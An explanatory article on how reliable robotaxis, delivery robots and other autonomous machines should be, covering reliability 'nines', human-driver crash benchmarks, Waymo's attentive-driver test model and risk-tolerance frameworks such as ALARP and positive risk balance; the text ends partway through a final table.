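# How reliable autonomous vehicles and robots should be before they operate among the public

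## What does a number of nines measure?

An autonomous agent is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the physical world without a person controlling each action. Several kinds now work among the public. Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. An automated driving system, which includes both hardware and software, does all of the driving within set conditions. Delivery robots take food and parcels along pavements. Humanoid robots and other mobile machines have begun to enter homes.

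Robotaxi passengers and home robot owners choose to use them, but many of the people near the machines, such as pedestrians and visiting children, never agreed to the risk. Safety engineers use the term "vulnerable road users" for people on the road without a vehicle's protection, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Most of the evidence about how often such machines fail comes from cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Its rival Tesla had driven just over 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Sina Finance's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript* (2026).

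### Nines and their units

Engineers often state reliability as the number of nines at the start of a success rate, so 99% is two nines and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten.

A number of nines is meaningful only when its unit is specified. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from its handbook on running large online services, gives two examples. A service with four nines of uptime can be down for up to 52.56 minutes a year. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with four nines of successful requests can fail up to 250 of them daily. Google mostly uses the second measure because a worldwide service is nearly always working somewhere, so its uptime would look good even during serious local problems.

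The choice of unit matters even more for a machine in the street. An imaginary robotaxi responds wrongly to a pedestrian once in a million encounters. It meets 10 pedestrians a mile, averages 20 miles an hour and makes five-mile trips, so it fails once in 100,000 miles, 20,000 trips or 5,000 hours. It therefore has six nines per encounter, five per mile, four per trip and three per hour.

The unit also needs a definition. If the operator counts only the pedestrians who cross in front of the car, perhaps one in ten of those it passes, the six nines per encounter become five with no change in the car. A success rate per passenger trip could also leave out all driving without a passenger, even though pedestrians encounter empty cars too. Such driving makes up nearly half of Waymo's current miles in California, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*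 (Hubbard, 2026).

The number of nines also depends on what counts as a failure. *The March of Nines*, an essay on the writer Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, puts human drivers at roughly six nines per mile if failure means a crash with an injury, and roughly eight if it means a death.

### Doing the task and doing no harm

Reliability means that a machine succeeds at its task, while safety means that it doesn't harm the people it serves or anyone else. A delivery robot that stops mid-delivery on a wide pavement has failed at its task but may not have endangered anyone. A robotaxi that completes every trip may still pass too close to cyclists on each one.

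Even in software, the number of errors can be a poor measure of harm. Google compares a contacts application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both could produce the same number of errors, but in the second case Google would consider it right to take the service down while engineers look for the fault. That gives up all reliability for a while to prevent harm. A machine that stops when its uncertainty is high makes the same trade, but stopping is only sometimes safe. A stationary car in a freeway lane is a hazard, and a two-legged robot that cuts its power falls over.

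A safety judgement can differ greatly from a count of injuries. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Both statements can be true. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that "getting lucky doesn't scale". He holds that an event that could have been severe remains a safety problem even if it ends harmlessly.

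### What goes into risk

The chance of failure is one factor in risk among several. For a machine that moves among pedestrians, a simple version of the sum is:

expected harm per mile = encounters per mile × chance of failure per encounter × chance that a failure causes harm × severity of that harm

The first factor is exposure, meaning how often the machine encounters a situation in which it could cause harm. Total exposure grows with the fleet, so an operator whose vehicles drive ten times as far needs one more nine to keep the weekly number of failures the same. Koopman attributes the recent run of robotaxi incidents partly to greater exposure, because more vehicles covering more miles in more cities encounter more unusual situations.

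An operator can also cut exposure without improving the machine, by narrowing its operating domain. This is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its designers intend it to work. After the California order, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued driverless service on surface streets. Its cars became no better at interpreting construction zones, but they no longer encountered those on freeways while driverless. Because reliability depends on operating conditions, nines measured in one domain do not apply to another. Koopman gives the example of a system trained only on data from sunny days, which may well struggle in rain.

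Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures have been taken. It is never zero for a machine heavy enough to hurt someone, and it is hard to estimate because part of it comes from situations that nobody thought of. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that the vocabulary of the industry's safety standards fits this part poorly, because it concentrates on hazards that engineers have specifically identified and carries assumptions from vehicles that a human supervises. Without a driver, nobody in the car can improvise when an unidentified hazard appears. Robotaxi companies fill some of this gap with remote staff who advise the car when it requests help, so a robotaxi service's number of nines depends partly on them.

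### From failures to injuries: a hypothetical fleet

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and meets 10 pedestrians a mile. The pedestrian count is an assumption, but the mileage is realistic. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo drives 50 million miles a quarter, a little under 4 million a week, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the weekly figure at 6 million by late November.

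The imaginary fleet has 40 million encounters a week. It would fail in 4,000 of them at four nines per encounter (99.99%) and in 40 at six nines (99.9999%).

A failure here means that the car misjudges a pedestrian, for instance by detecting her late or predicting that she will wait when she is about to step out. Usually this causes no harm, because she was never going to be in the car's way. The table traces failures through to injuries, using fractions invented only to keep the arithmetic easy.

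| Stage | Assumed share that reaches it | Per week at four nines | Per week at six nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car misjudges a pedestrian | | 4,000 | 40 |
| The pedestrian is in its path or about to be | 1 in 20 | 200 | 2 |
| Late braking and backup systems do not resolve it | 1 in 50 | 4 | 0.04 |
| The pedestrian does not get clear | 1 in 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| The contact is hard enough to injure | 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.01 |

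On these assumptions, one failure in 4,000 injures somebody. The fleet causes an injury every week at four nines and about one every two years at six nines.

Each stage has a counterpart on real streets. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any plan that risks a collision. Low speed shortens the stopping distance and softens any impact. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo has reported to the federal regulator, the change in speed was below one mile an hour. This indicates that many collisions between vehicles are mild, but the figure excludes crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so it doesn't measure the harm to people on foot.

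The real record also shows that an injury count alone is not enough to work out how often the cars failed. Waymo lists seven crashes with an injured pedestrian in its 271.3 million miles, regardless of fault. At the assumed 10 pedestrians a mile, those miles contain about 2.7 billion encounters. If the cars had four nines per encounter, they failed about 271,000 times, and about one failure in 39,000 led to an injury. If they had six nines, they failed about 2,700 times, and about one failure in 390 led to an injury. Both rates are consistent with the seven crashes, so measuring the nines per encounter also requires counting the failures that hurt nobody.

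Multiplying through the table also assumes that the stages are independent, which they may not be. Glare that hides a pedestrian from the cameras can also delay the braking. Some failures are also systematic. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), written for the driving-technology company Mobileye, describes a hypothetical motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road facing the traffic. A system might get this scene wrong every time, leaving the rider with almost no protection, but the scene is so rare that the average time between failures could still look acceptable. An average over millions of ordinary encounters therefore poorly describes the risk to someone the system consistently misreads.

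### Why each nine tends to cost more

The Technium's essay traces the phrase "march of nines" to high technology in general, where chipmakers have long struggled to add nines to the purity of silicon and hosting companies to their uptime. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, applied it to cars in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work." He recalled that a flawless demonstration ride in a Waymo car in about 2014 made him think the product was close. He loosely estimated that the team gained two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

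Other estimates are higher. The Technium's essay reports that some technologists believe each nine takes ten times the effort of the last, and Google warns that one step in reliability may cost 100 times more than the step before. These are rules of thumb from experience, not figures derived from a fleet's accounts. But even if each nine takes the same work, as in Karpathy's milder version, the work needed to avoid each failure rises steeply. Over 1,000 attempts, going from one nine to two removes 90 failures, while going from two to three removes only nine, so each failure avoided in the second step takes ten times as much work.

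The usual explanation is that a great many rare problems remain after the common ones are fixed. Koopman (2018) illustrated this with two imaginary cars, each of which meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. The first car's surprises come in 100 kinds, each appearing once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers have seen every kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. The second car's surprises come in 100,000 kinds, each appearing once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals only about 1% of these kinds, and fixing them all reduces the average rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

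The example depends on each kind of surprise needing its own fix. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that this is usually the case, because rare problems differ in kind and patching one leaves the rest in place. Stop signs are a small example. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* recounts from a 2020 talk by Karpathy that construction workers wave them, school buses carry them and leaves cover them, and that Tesla's engineers had to train the software specifically on the leaf-covered ones. A fix can also fail. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses.

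*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes a further difficulty, specific to machine learning. A learning system improves by averaging small corrections over its training data, and uneventful driving contributes almost nothing but noise to the corrections that matter for safety. If one sample in a million is informative, then under the paper's assumptions the variance of the estimated correction is at least a million times what it would be with the informative samples alone. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua estimate how much more data a system would need if its developers ignored this problem. In their account, a model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to a small power, typically below 0.1. Cutting the error from one in a hundred to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, would then take about 10<sup>40</sup> times more data and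 a similar growth in the model.

No company could pay that, and the two use the figure to argue for a cheaper method, which Mobileye is building, in which software finds a class of failure, gathers or generates many variations of it, and trains the model on them. Waymo similarly rehearses rare events in simulation. The cost of a nine therefore depends a good deal on the method, and also on whether rare problems share causes. Patel suggested to Karpathy that newer models arrive with a general understanding of scenes, so they don't need training on every odd gesture from a person in the road. If so, one improvement could remove thousands of Koopman's surprises at once. Karpathy was not convinced, and thought that such models still had many gaps. Waymo's co-chief executive made a similar point in *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024). He said that the latest technique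 always makes it fairly easy to get started and that the hard problems lie in the "remaining 0.0001%", though he did not specify what that was a percentage of.

At some point an operator will decide that another nine isn't worth the money. Google's rule is to compare the cost of the improvement with the revenue it would recover. For a service with $1 million in revenue, going from three nines to four recovers about $900, so the company should pay for the improvement only if it costs less than that. The rule works when the company that pays for the improvement also gets the benefit. But much of the benefit of a more reliable robotaxi goes to pedestrians, and the company's calculation includes that benefit only to the extent that failures lead to lawsuits, regulatory action or lost customers.

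## Which human driver should be the yardstick?

People deciding how reliable a robotaxi should be usually start by comparing it with human drivers, who do the same job on the same streets and whose rates of death and injury are already officially recorded. The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. It depends on which drivers are included and how crashes are counted.

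### How often human drivers kill

About 16,750 people died on US roads in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 for every 100 million vehicle miles, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For all of 2025, NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. The dead included 6,529 pedestrians.

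NHTSA's *Children* (2026) counts 172 pedestrians aged 14 or under who died in 2024, the latest year with figures for children, down from 236 in 2015. It estimates that another 6,615 were injured. The number of children who died outside a vehicle is higher, because the count leaves out crashes on private property, including some driveways, and NHTSA doesn't class a baby in a stroller or a child on a scooter as a pedestrian.

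Great Britain's roads are less than half as deadly per mile as American roads. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates* puts the rate at 4.6 deaths per billion vehicle miles in the year to June 2025, or 0.46 per 100 million. But pedestrians make up a larger share of road deaths there, about a quarter in 2025 compared with 18% in the United States. Road Safety GB's *Drop in road fatalities in 2025 welcome* reports 372 pedestrian deaths that year, and TRL (2026), a transport research company, gives a total of 1,538 road deaths.

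### The human record in nines

The table below converts human crash and death rates into nines per mile. Most rates fall between whole numbers of nines, so the table also gives a decimal score, the negative base-10 logarithm of the rate. One failure in a million miles scores 6.0 and one in two million scores 6.3. The injury rows use the human benchmarks that Waymo publishes for the five urban areas it serves.

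| Event | Human rate | One per | Whole nines per mile | Decimal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury, Waymo's cities | 3.77 per million miles | 265,000 miles | 5 | 5.4 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death, Waymo's cities | 0.21 per million miles | 4.8 million miles | 6 | 6.7 |
| Road death, US, first half of 2026 | 1.02 per 100 million miles | 98 million miles | 7 | 7.99 |
| Road death, Great Britain | 0.46 per 100 million miles | 217 million miles | 8 | 8.3 |
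| Pedestrian death, US, 2025 | 0.20 per 100 million miles | 510 million miles | 8 | 8.7 |
| Child pedestrian death, US, 2024 | 0.005 per 100 million miles | 19 billion miles | 10 | 10.3 |

An average human-driven mile in Waymo's cities therefore has a six-nines chance of involving no serious injury. Over most miles a car meets no child on foot, so the ten nines for child pedestrians are not evidence that drivers are especially good at avoiding hitting children.

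Whole nines are too coarse for comparing drivers. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the US death rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99 per 100 million miles, which counts as eight nines, while the half-year figure of 1.02 counts as seven. Halving deaths adds only 0.3 of a nine. The British and American death rates differ by about a third of a nine, yet at the British rate about 21,000 fewer people would have died on US roads in 2025. Most of the dispute over which human driver to use as a yardstick concerns differences of this size.

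### How the counting moves the benchmark

Road death rates vary greatly by place. For early 2026, NHTSA estimates 0.49 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.55 in Arizona. A national average also includes rural roads, where 43% of the deaths in 2025 occurred, while robotaxis work mainly in cities.

Waymo builds its benchmark from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties it serves. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The resulting human injury-crash rates range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A robotaxi with three injury crashes per million miles would have them less than half as often as human drivers in San Francisco, but about 50% more often than those in Phoenix.

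The rate of one kind of harm is also a poor guide to the rate of another. Arizona has one of the highest traffic death rates in the country, but Phoenix has the lowest injury benchmark of Waymo's five areas. The death rate covers every road in the state, while the injury benchmark covers only city streets.

These adjustments do not account for time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot correct for this because the mileage data it uses are annual averages. The benchmark is therefore too strict for a fleet that works mostly at night and too lenient for one that works mostly by day.

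The benchmark also changes over time. US traffic deaths fell from 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021 to 1.10 in 2025. A machine with a constant rate of 1.2 would have been safer than the average American driver in 2021 but less safe in 2025.

Using the wrong unit can distort a comparison as much as using the wrong city. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company records only its own cars' miles and crashes, so it has to compare its crash rate with the number of crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers, as Waymo's benchmarks do. Nationally, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would therefore look about a third worse than human drivers if it were wrongly compared with the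 crash figure, when it is about a quarter better by the crashed-vehicle figure. The official death rate of 1.02 is based on people killed per mile driven by all vehicles, so it can't be compared directly with a fleet's fatal crashes per mile.

Many human drivers never report their crashes to the police, whereas robotaxi operators must tell the federal regulator about any contact that causes damage or injury. To correct for this, Waymo uses an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. On that estimate, every 68 crashes in police files represent 100 actual crashes, which raises the human injury benchmark by about 47%. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the 82% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports for its own cars would shrink to about 74%. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between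 cities. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries, so if police miss any of those crashes, that comparison makes its cars look worse against human drivers than they are.

Even the death rate depends on which deaths are counted. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* give 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, a tenth higher than NHTSA's figure. The Council includes deaths away from public roads and deaths up to a year after the crash, while NHTSA counts only deaths on public roads within 30 days.

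### The average driver and stricter alternatives

The average of all drivers has by far the best data, because police reports and mileage estimates cover everybody. Waymo compares its cars with this average in the safety record it publishes. It argues that this comparison shows the effect of its cars on the status quo, which is also what researchers wanted to know about electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking.

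The human average is a modest standard for a machine. It includes people who drove drunk, sped or looked at their phones, so a machine could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, question "whether a merely average driver is even the right baseline". Waymo relies on its internal safety process to judge whether its cars are safe enough, and doesn't treat the comparison with the human average as proof.

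Excluding drunk drivers from the yardstick would raise the standard only slightly for pedestrian deaths. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) estimates that 15% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2024 involved a driver with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 grams per decilitre, the legal limit in nearly every state. If drunk drivers covered a negligible share of the miles, excluding them would lower the rate of fatal pedestrian crashes per mile by 15%, or 0.07 of a nine. If they covered more, the rate would fall by less, because their miles would be excluded too. Alcohol plays a larger part in the deaths of children. Of all children killed on US roads in 2024, most of whom were vehicle occupants, 21% died in crashes involving a drunk driver.

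Calculating an exact crash rate for sober drivers would require knowing how many miles people drive drunk, and official mileage figures don't separate those out. Waymo calls a comparison with sober drivers valuable but says this gap makes a local estimate difficult. Sober drivers can also be tired or distracted, so even an exact rate would reflect a good deal of bad driving.

Drivers of new cars are a fairer comparison in one respect. A robotaxi is also a new vehicle with modern brakes and airbags, so some of its advantage over the average driver may come from the car rather than the software. NHTSA estimates that 7,510 people died in 2025 in passenger vehicles less than ten years old and 12,980 in older ones, but it doesn't give the miles each group drove, so these figures don't show which had the higher death rate per mile. They also cover only people inside the vehicles, and for pedestrians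 it matters more whether the car brakes automatically.

Insurance records can also provide a yardstick. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare third-party claims against Waymo's cars with claims against people driving the latest generation of vehicles. This benchmark is stricter than the average driver and uses existing data. But claims depend on legal liability, so they are a less reliable measure of injuries that were the other party's fault.

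In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead uses the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers as its yardstick. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) quotes a draft international standard on testing that uses nearly the same words and suggests that a machine should prevent any accident such a driver could prevent.

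Yoshida and Koopman favour the careful and competent driver as the yardstick because it covers conduct as well as crashes. They point to British police guidance on careless and dangerous driving, whose examples include braking unnecessarily, running a red light by mistake and turning into another vehicle's path. A robotaxi that passed stopped school buses every week without hitting a child would fail this test, even though those violations wouldn't raise its crash rate. But no crash rate exists for careful and competent drivers, because police files don't identify them and nobody records their miles. People can therefore use the standard to judge a particular piece of driving, but not to derive a numerical reliability target.

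### The attentive-driver model

Waymo makes up for the missing data by simulating a good driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described a simulated reference driver whose reaction time, steering and braking came from recordings of real people. The later version, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), models how an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger would respond when somebody else does something surprising.

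Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, explain how it operates. Its reaction time comes from data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. The researchers fitted a straight line to those data:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to build up. It is short when the car ahead brakes hard and longer when a car drifts slowly out of its lane. Drivers respond faster when the ramp-up time is shorter.

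Lowering the intercept makes the model react faster in every situation, much like picking a faster group of human drivers. Waymo's software has to match a quicker imaginary driver in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in conflicts with vehicles, because Waymo uses a lower intercept for them. At 30 miles an hour, each tenth of a second saved cuts the distance the car travels before it starts to brake by 4.4 feet.

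Waymo then runs its own software and the model through the same simulated conflicts. Many of these come from sensor recordings on a test track, where staff drive real vehicles and use mannequins as pedestrians when a live person would be in danger. In each conflict, the model tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo counts the best result. A real driver has to choose one without knowing the outcome, so this makes the model a little better than a human.

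To pass, Waymo's software must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious-injury events. It must do so within each type of conflict, and also for vehicles and vulnerable road users separately, so good results with cars can't make up for bad results with pedestrians. It can still do worse than the model in some individual scenarios.

A simulated crash counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 5% for crashes between vehicles, or 1.5% for child pedestrians. Waymo set the children's threshold low because its injury estimates did not account for age and because a car's lower front is more likely to strike a child. The adult threshold is oddly lenient by comparison. An impact with an 8% chance of seriously injuring someone counts as a serious-injury event if that person is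 in a car but not if they are an adult on foot, though it still counts as a collision.

The model is a demanding standard. When Waymo's researchers substituted it for the responding driver in reconstructed fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk. Cutting the risk to about a sixth is a gain of 0.8 of a nine, if the model would also have avoided a crash in every conflict where real drivers did. No person drives like this all the time, because everyone looks away from the road now and then.

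But the test results can't be converted into a crash rate, or into nines per mile, because Kusano and colleagues did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur on real streets. The test also covers only conflicts that somebody else starts. Waymo uses other methods to look for sensor failures and other faults in its own system. And Waymo, the company being tested, chooses the intercept, which affects how fast the benchmark driver reacts.

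A deeper objection to any model of human reactions is that a machine may be able to do better. The test gives little weight to crashes that the model could not have avoided, on the grounds that they don't help tell good performance from bad. A car would therefore still pass if it could have stopped in time but reacted only as fast as a person.

A 2023 crash in San Francisco shows how the choice of yardstick can change the assessment of a robotaxi. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. According to Koopman's *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, the robotaxi could have stopped before hitting her, but only by reacting faster than an alert human. It would probably still meet the standard set by an attentive-driver model for that impact. A careful and competent driver might have avoided the impact by slowing down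 earlier, whereas the robotaxi had accelerated towards the woman while she was still in the crosswalk. After stopping, the robotaxi moved off again and dragged her down the street, which Koopman believes no human driver would have done. Tests of collision avoidance don't cover what a car does after a collision, and an average crash rate includes the whole event as one serious-injury crash.

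## How is a tolerable level of risk set?

A human benchmark describes how much harm drivers do now. Deciding how much harm a machine may do is a separate step, and most established methods for it are older than driverless cars. ISO 21448, an international standard, covers cars whose automation works as built but misjudges the road. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard lists four such methods as possible grounds for accepting a risk. One comes from British safety law, two from European railways and one from a German ethics commission.

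Authorities have mostly set a tolerable level of risk for human drivers without stating a figure. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) points out that an urban speed limit implies a judgement about how much risk is acceptable in exchange for traffic flow.

### Inferring tolerance from behaviour

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring the acceptable level of risk from past accident and economic statistics. He assumed that a society finds a rough balance between the risks and benefits of each activity by trial and error, so the statistics reflect what it accepts. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimated benefits for activities such as hunting, driving, flying and using electricity. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk in voluntary activities than in involuntary ones with the same benefit, and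 that the risk they accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. An activity with twice the benefit could therefore carry about eight times the risk. For a robotaxi, the tolerable risk would be about 1,000 times higher for passengers, who chose the ride, than for pedestrians, whose exposure is involuntary.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues replied in 1978 that the risks people have put up with in the past may not be risks they find acceptable. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, and their estimates of current risk had little systematic relation to their estimates of benefit. Risk rose with benefit only after the researchers adjusted each risk to the level participants called acceptable.

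The objection to Starr doesn't depend on the members of one civic group, who are a narrow sample. Americans keep driving despite about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, but that doesn't mean they would approve the same rate for a new technology.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires a company to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The company may stop only when the money, time or trouble needed for the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, names *Edwards v. National Coal Board* as the key case behind this rule. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine, and held that this meant weighing the risk against the measures needed to remove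 it.

The numbers came later, from a 1992 document on nuclear power stations that divided risk into three regions, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which was written for sites that handle dangerous chemicals. The 1992 document, which the nuclear regulator ONR publishes, says regulators of other major industries were already adopting its approach, though not always its limits. HSE extended the approach to hazards in general in 2001. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe the 2001 version as widely used in industry.

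HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 document, draws the boundaries in terms of one person's chance of dying in a year:

- Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society", the risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable.
- Between those levels, it is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

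HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do far better and because public concern often matters more than the number. It gives the example of domestic gas, which killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain in the late 1990s. That risk is below the broadly acceptable level, but HSE still took enforcement action because some of the deaths happened where landlords had skipped cheap safety checks.

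HSE begins with accepted good practice and expects companies to follow it regardless of any risk estimate. Where a new hazard has no such practice yet, as is largely the case with driverless cars, the company has to compare the available precautions directly.

### Two railway rules

French railways require a new system to be overall at least as good as the comparable existing one, a rule known as GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*). Because the comparison is overall, designers can accept more of one hazard in return for less of another. The rule has no fixed numerical limit, so the limit is the existing system's risk level.

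The level of safety required therefore depends heavily on which predecessor is chosen. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe GAMAB as a comparison with "existing or previous systems". The first robotaxi company in a city would be compared with human drivers, but the second could be compared with the first company's robotaxis, so the standard would tighten as the technology improved.

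European rail law also compares risk with past performance, but separately for each category of risk. A decision on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, defines a "national reference value" as the maximum tolerable level for one category of rail risk in one country. Passengers, staff, level-crossing users and trespassers have separate values, so fewer passenger deaths cannot make up for more deaths at crossings. The values differ widely because they partly reflect each country's own safety record. For people outside the named groups, Slovenia's permitted rate per train-kilometre was six times the Czech Republic's.

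Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a rule from German railway engineering, compares a new system's risk with a person's overall risk of death rather than with the risk of an older train. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group in a developed country, which occurs among children of roughly 5 to 15. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add about a twentieth of it, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year, assuming each person is exposed to about 20 such systems. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, summarises the aim as a "minimal effect on overall risk". Death rates at those ages have since fallen below the standard's figure, so current data would give a stricter limit.

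The MEM calculation does not include the system's usefulness or the amount of travel. A railway gets the same risk allowance per person if it carries ten times as many people the same distance each, but it has to be ten times safer per mile if everyone travels ten times as far.

### Pricing a death avoided

Analysts use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. To compare deaths with money, they use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a population would pay to prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 for a measure that cut each person's chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses roughly that value. The economist Thomas Schelling set out this willingness-to-pay approach in 1968, and later researchers estimated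 the value largely from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs.

The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends the method as a guide to how much of its limited resources society wants to spend on preventing deaths. It also recommends that officials find out what worries the public, and why, alongside the technical analysis. In practice, regulations have not followed a single price for preventing a death. By one estimate, a 1972 American asbestos standard cost $7.4 million per life saved, and its 1986 successor cost $89.3 million.

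This calculation is broader than Google's rule of comparing the cost of an improvement with the revenue it recovers, because it counts benefits to pedestrians as well as to the company. But it sets no upper limit on risk, and HSE objects that a very dangerous activity could pass if its benefits were large enough. The British framework therefore adds a limit and deliberately weights the comparison in favour of safety.

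### Positive risk balance

The method that carmakers cite most often for driverless cars comes from Germany. In 2016 the federal transport minister appointed a 14-member ethics commission led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. Under Rule 2, authorities may license automated systems only if the systems are expected to do less harm than human drivers, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". Under Rule 3, technically unavoidable risk does not rule out introducing the systems if that balance is positive.

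The commission gave no figure for how large the improvement must be, so an improvement of 1% would satisfy the wording of rule 2. But rule 2 also sets the long-term aim of preventing harm completely, and rule 11 obliges manufacturers to keep improving systems they have already sold, where this is possible and reasonable. Rule 5 calls for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

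The phrase has since spread without most of these additions. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, report that the German car industry in particular has used positive risk balance as its guide to acceptable safety. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that it is gaining attention over older criteria and that the committee drafting ISO 5083, a safety standard for automated driving, drew on the commission's recommendations.

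The requirement's meaning has also changed. The commission compared machines with "human driving", while Op den Camp and de Gelder define it as lower risk than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. Their version is stricter because a machine cannot meet it merely by being safer than the old cars it replaces.

### Targets for aircraft and electronics

Engineers in other industries work to much lower limits on risk. American and European certification rules for large aircraft require that any system failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about once in a billion flight hours. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and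 divided that rate equally among them, which gave one in a billion hours for each.

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 26262 adapts the approach to cars and has four automotive levels (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. Engineers assign an ASIL based on how severe the harm from a fault could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A fault that disables the brakes at speed would typically be rated D.

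| Target | Dangerous failures permitted per hour | At 30 mph, one per |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, each catastrophic failure condition | about 1 in 1 billion | 30 billion miles |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 to 30 billion miles |
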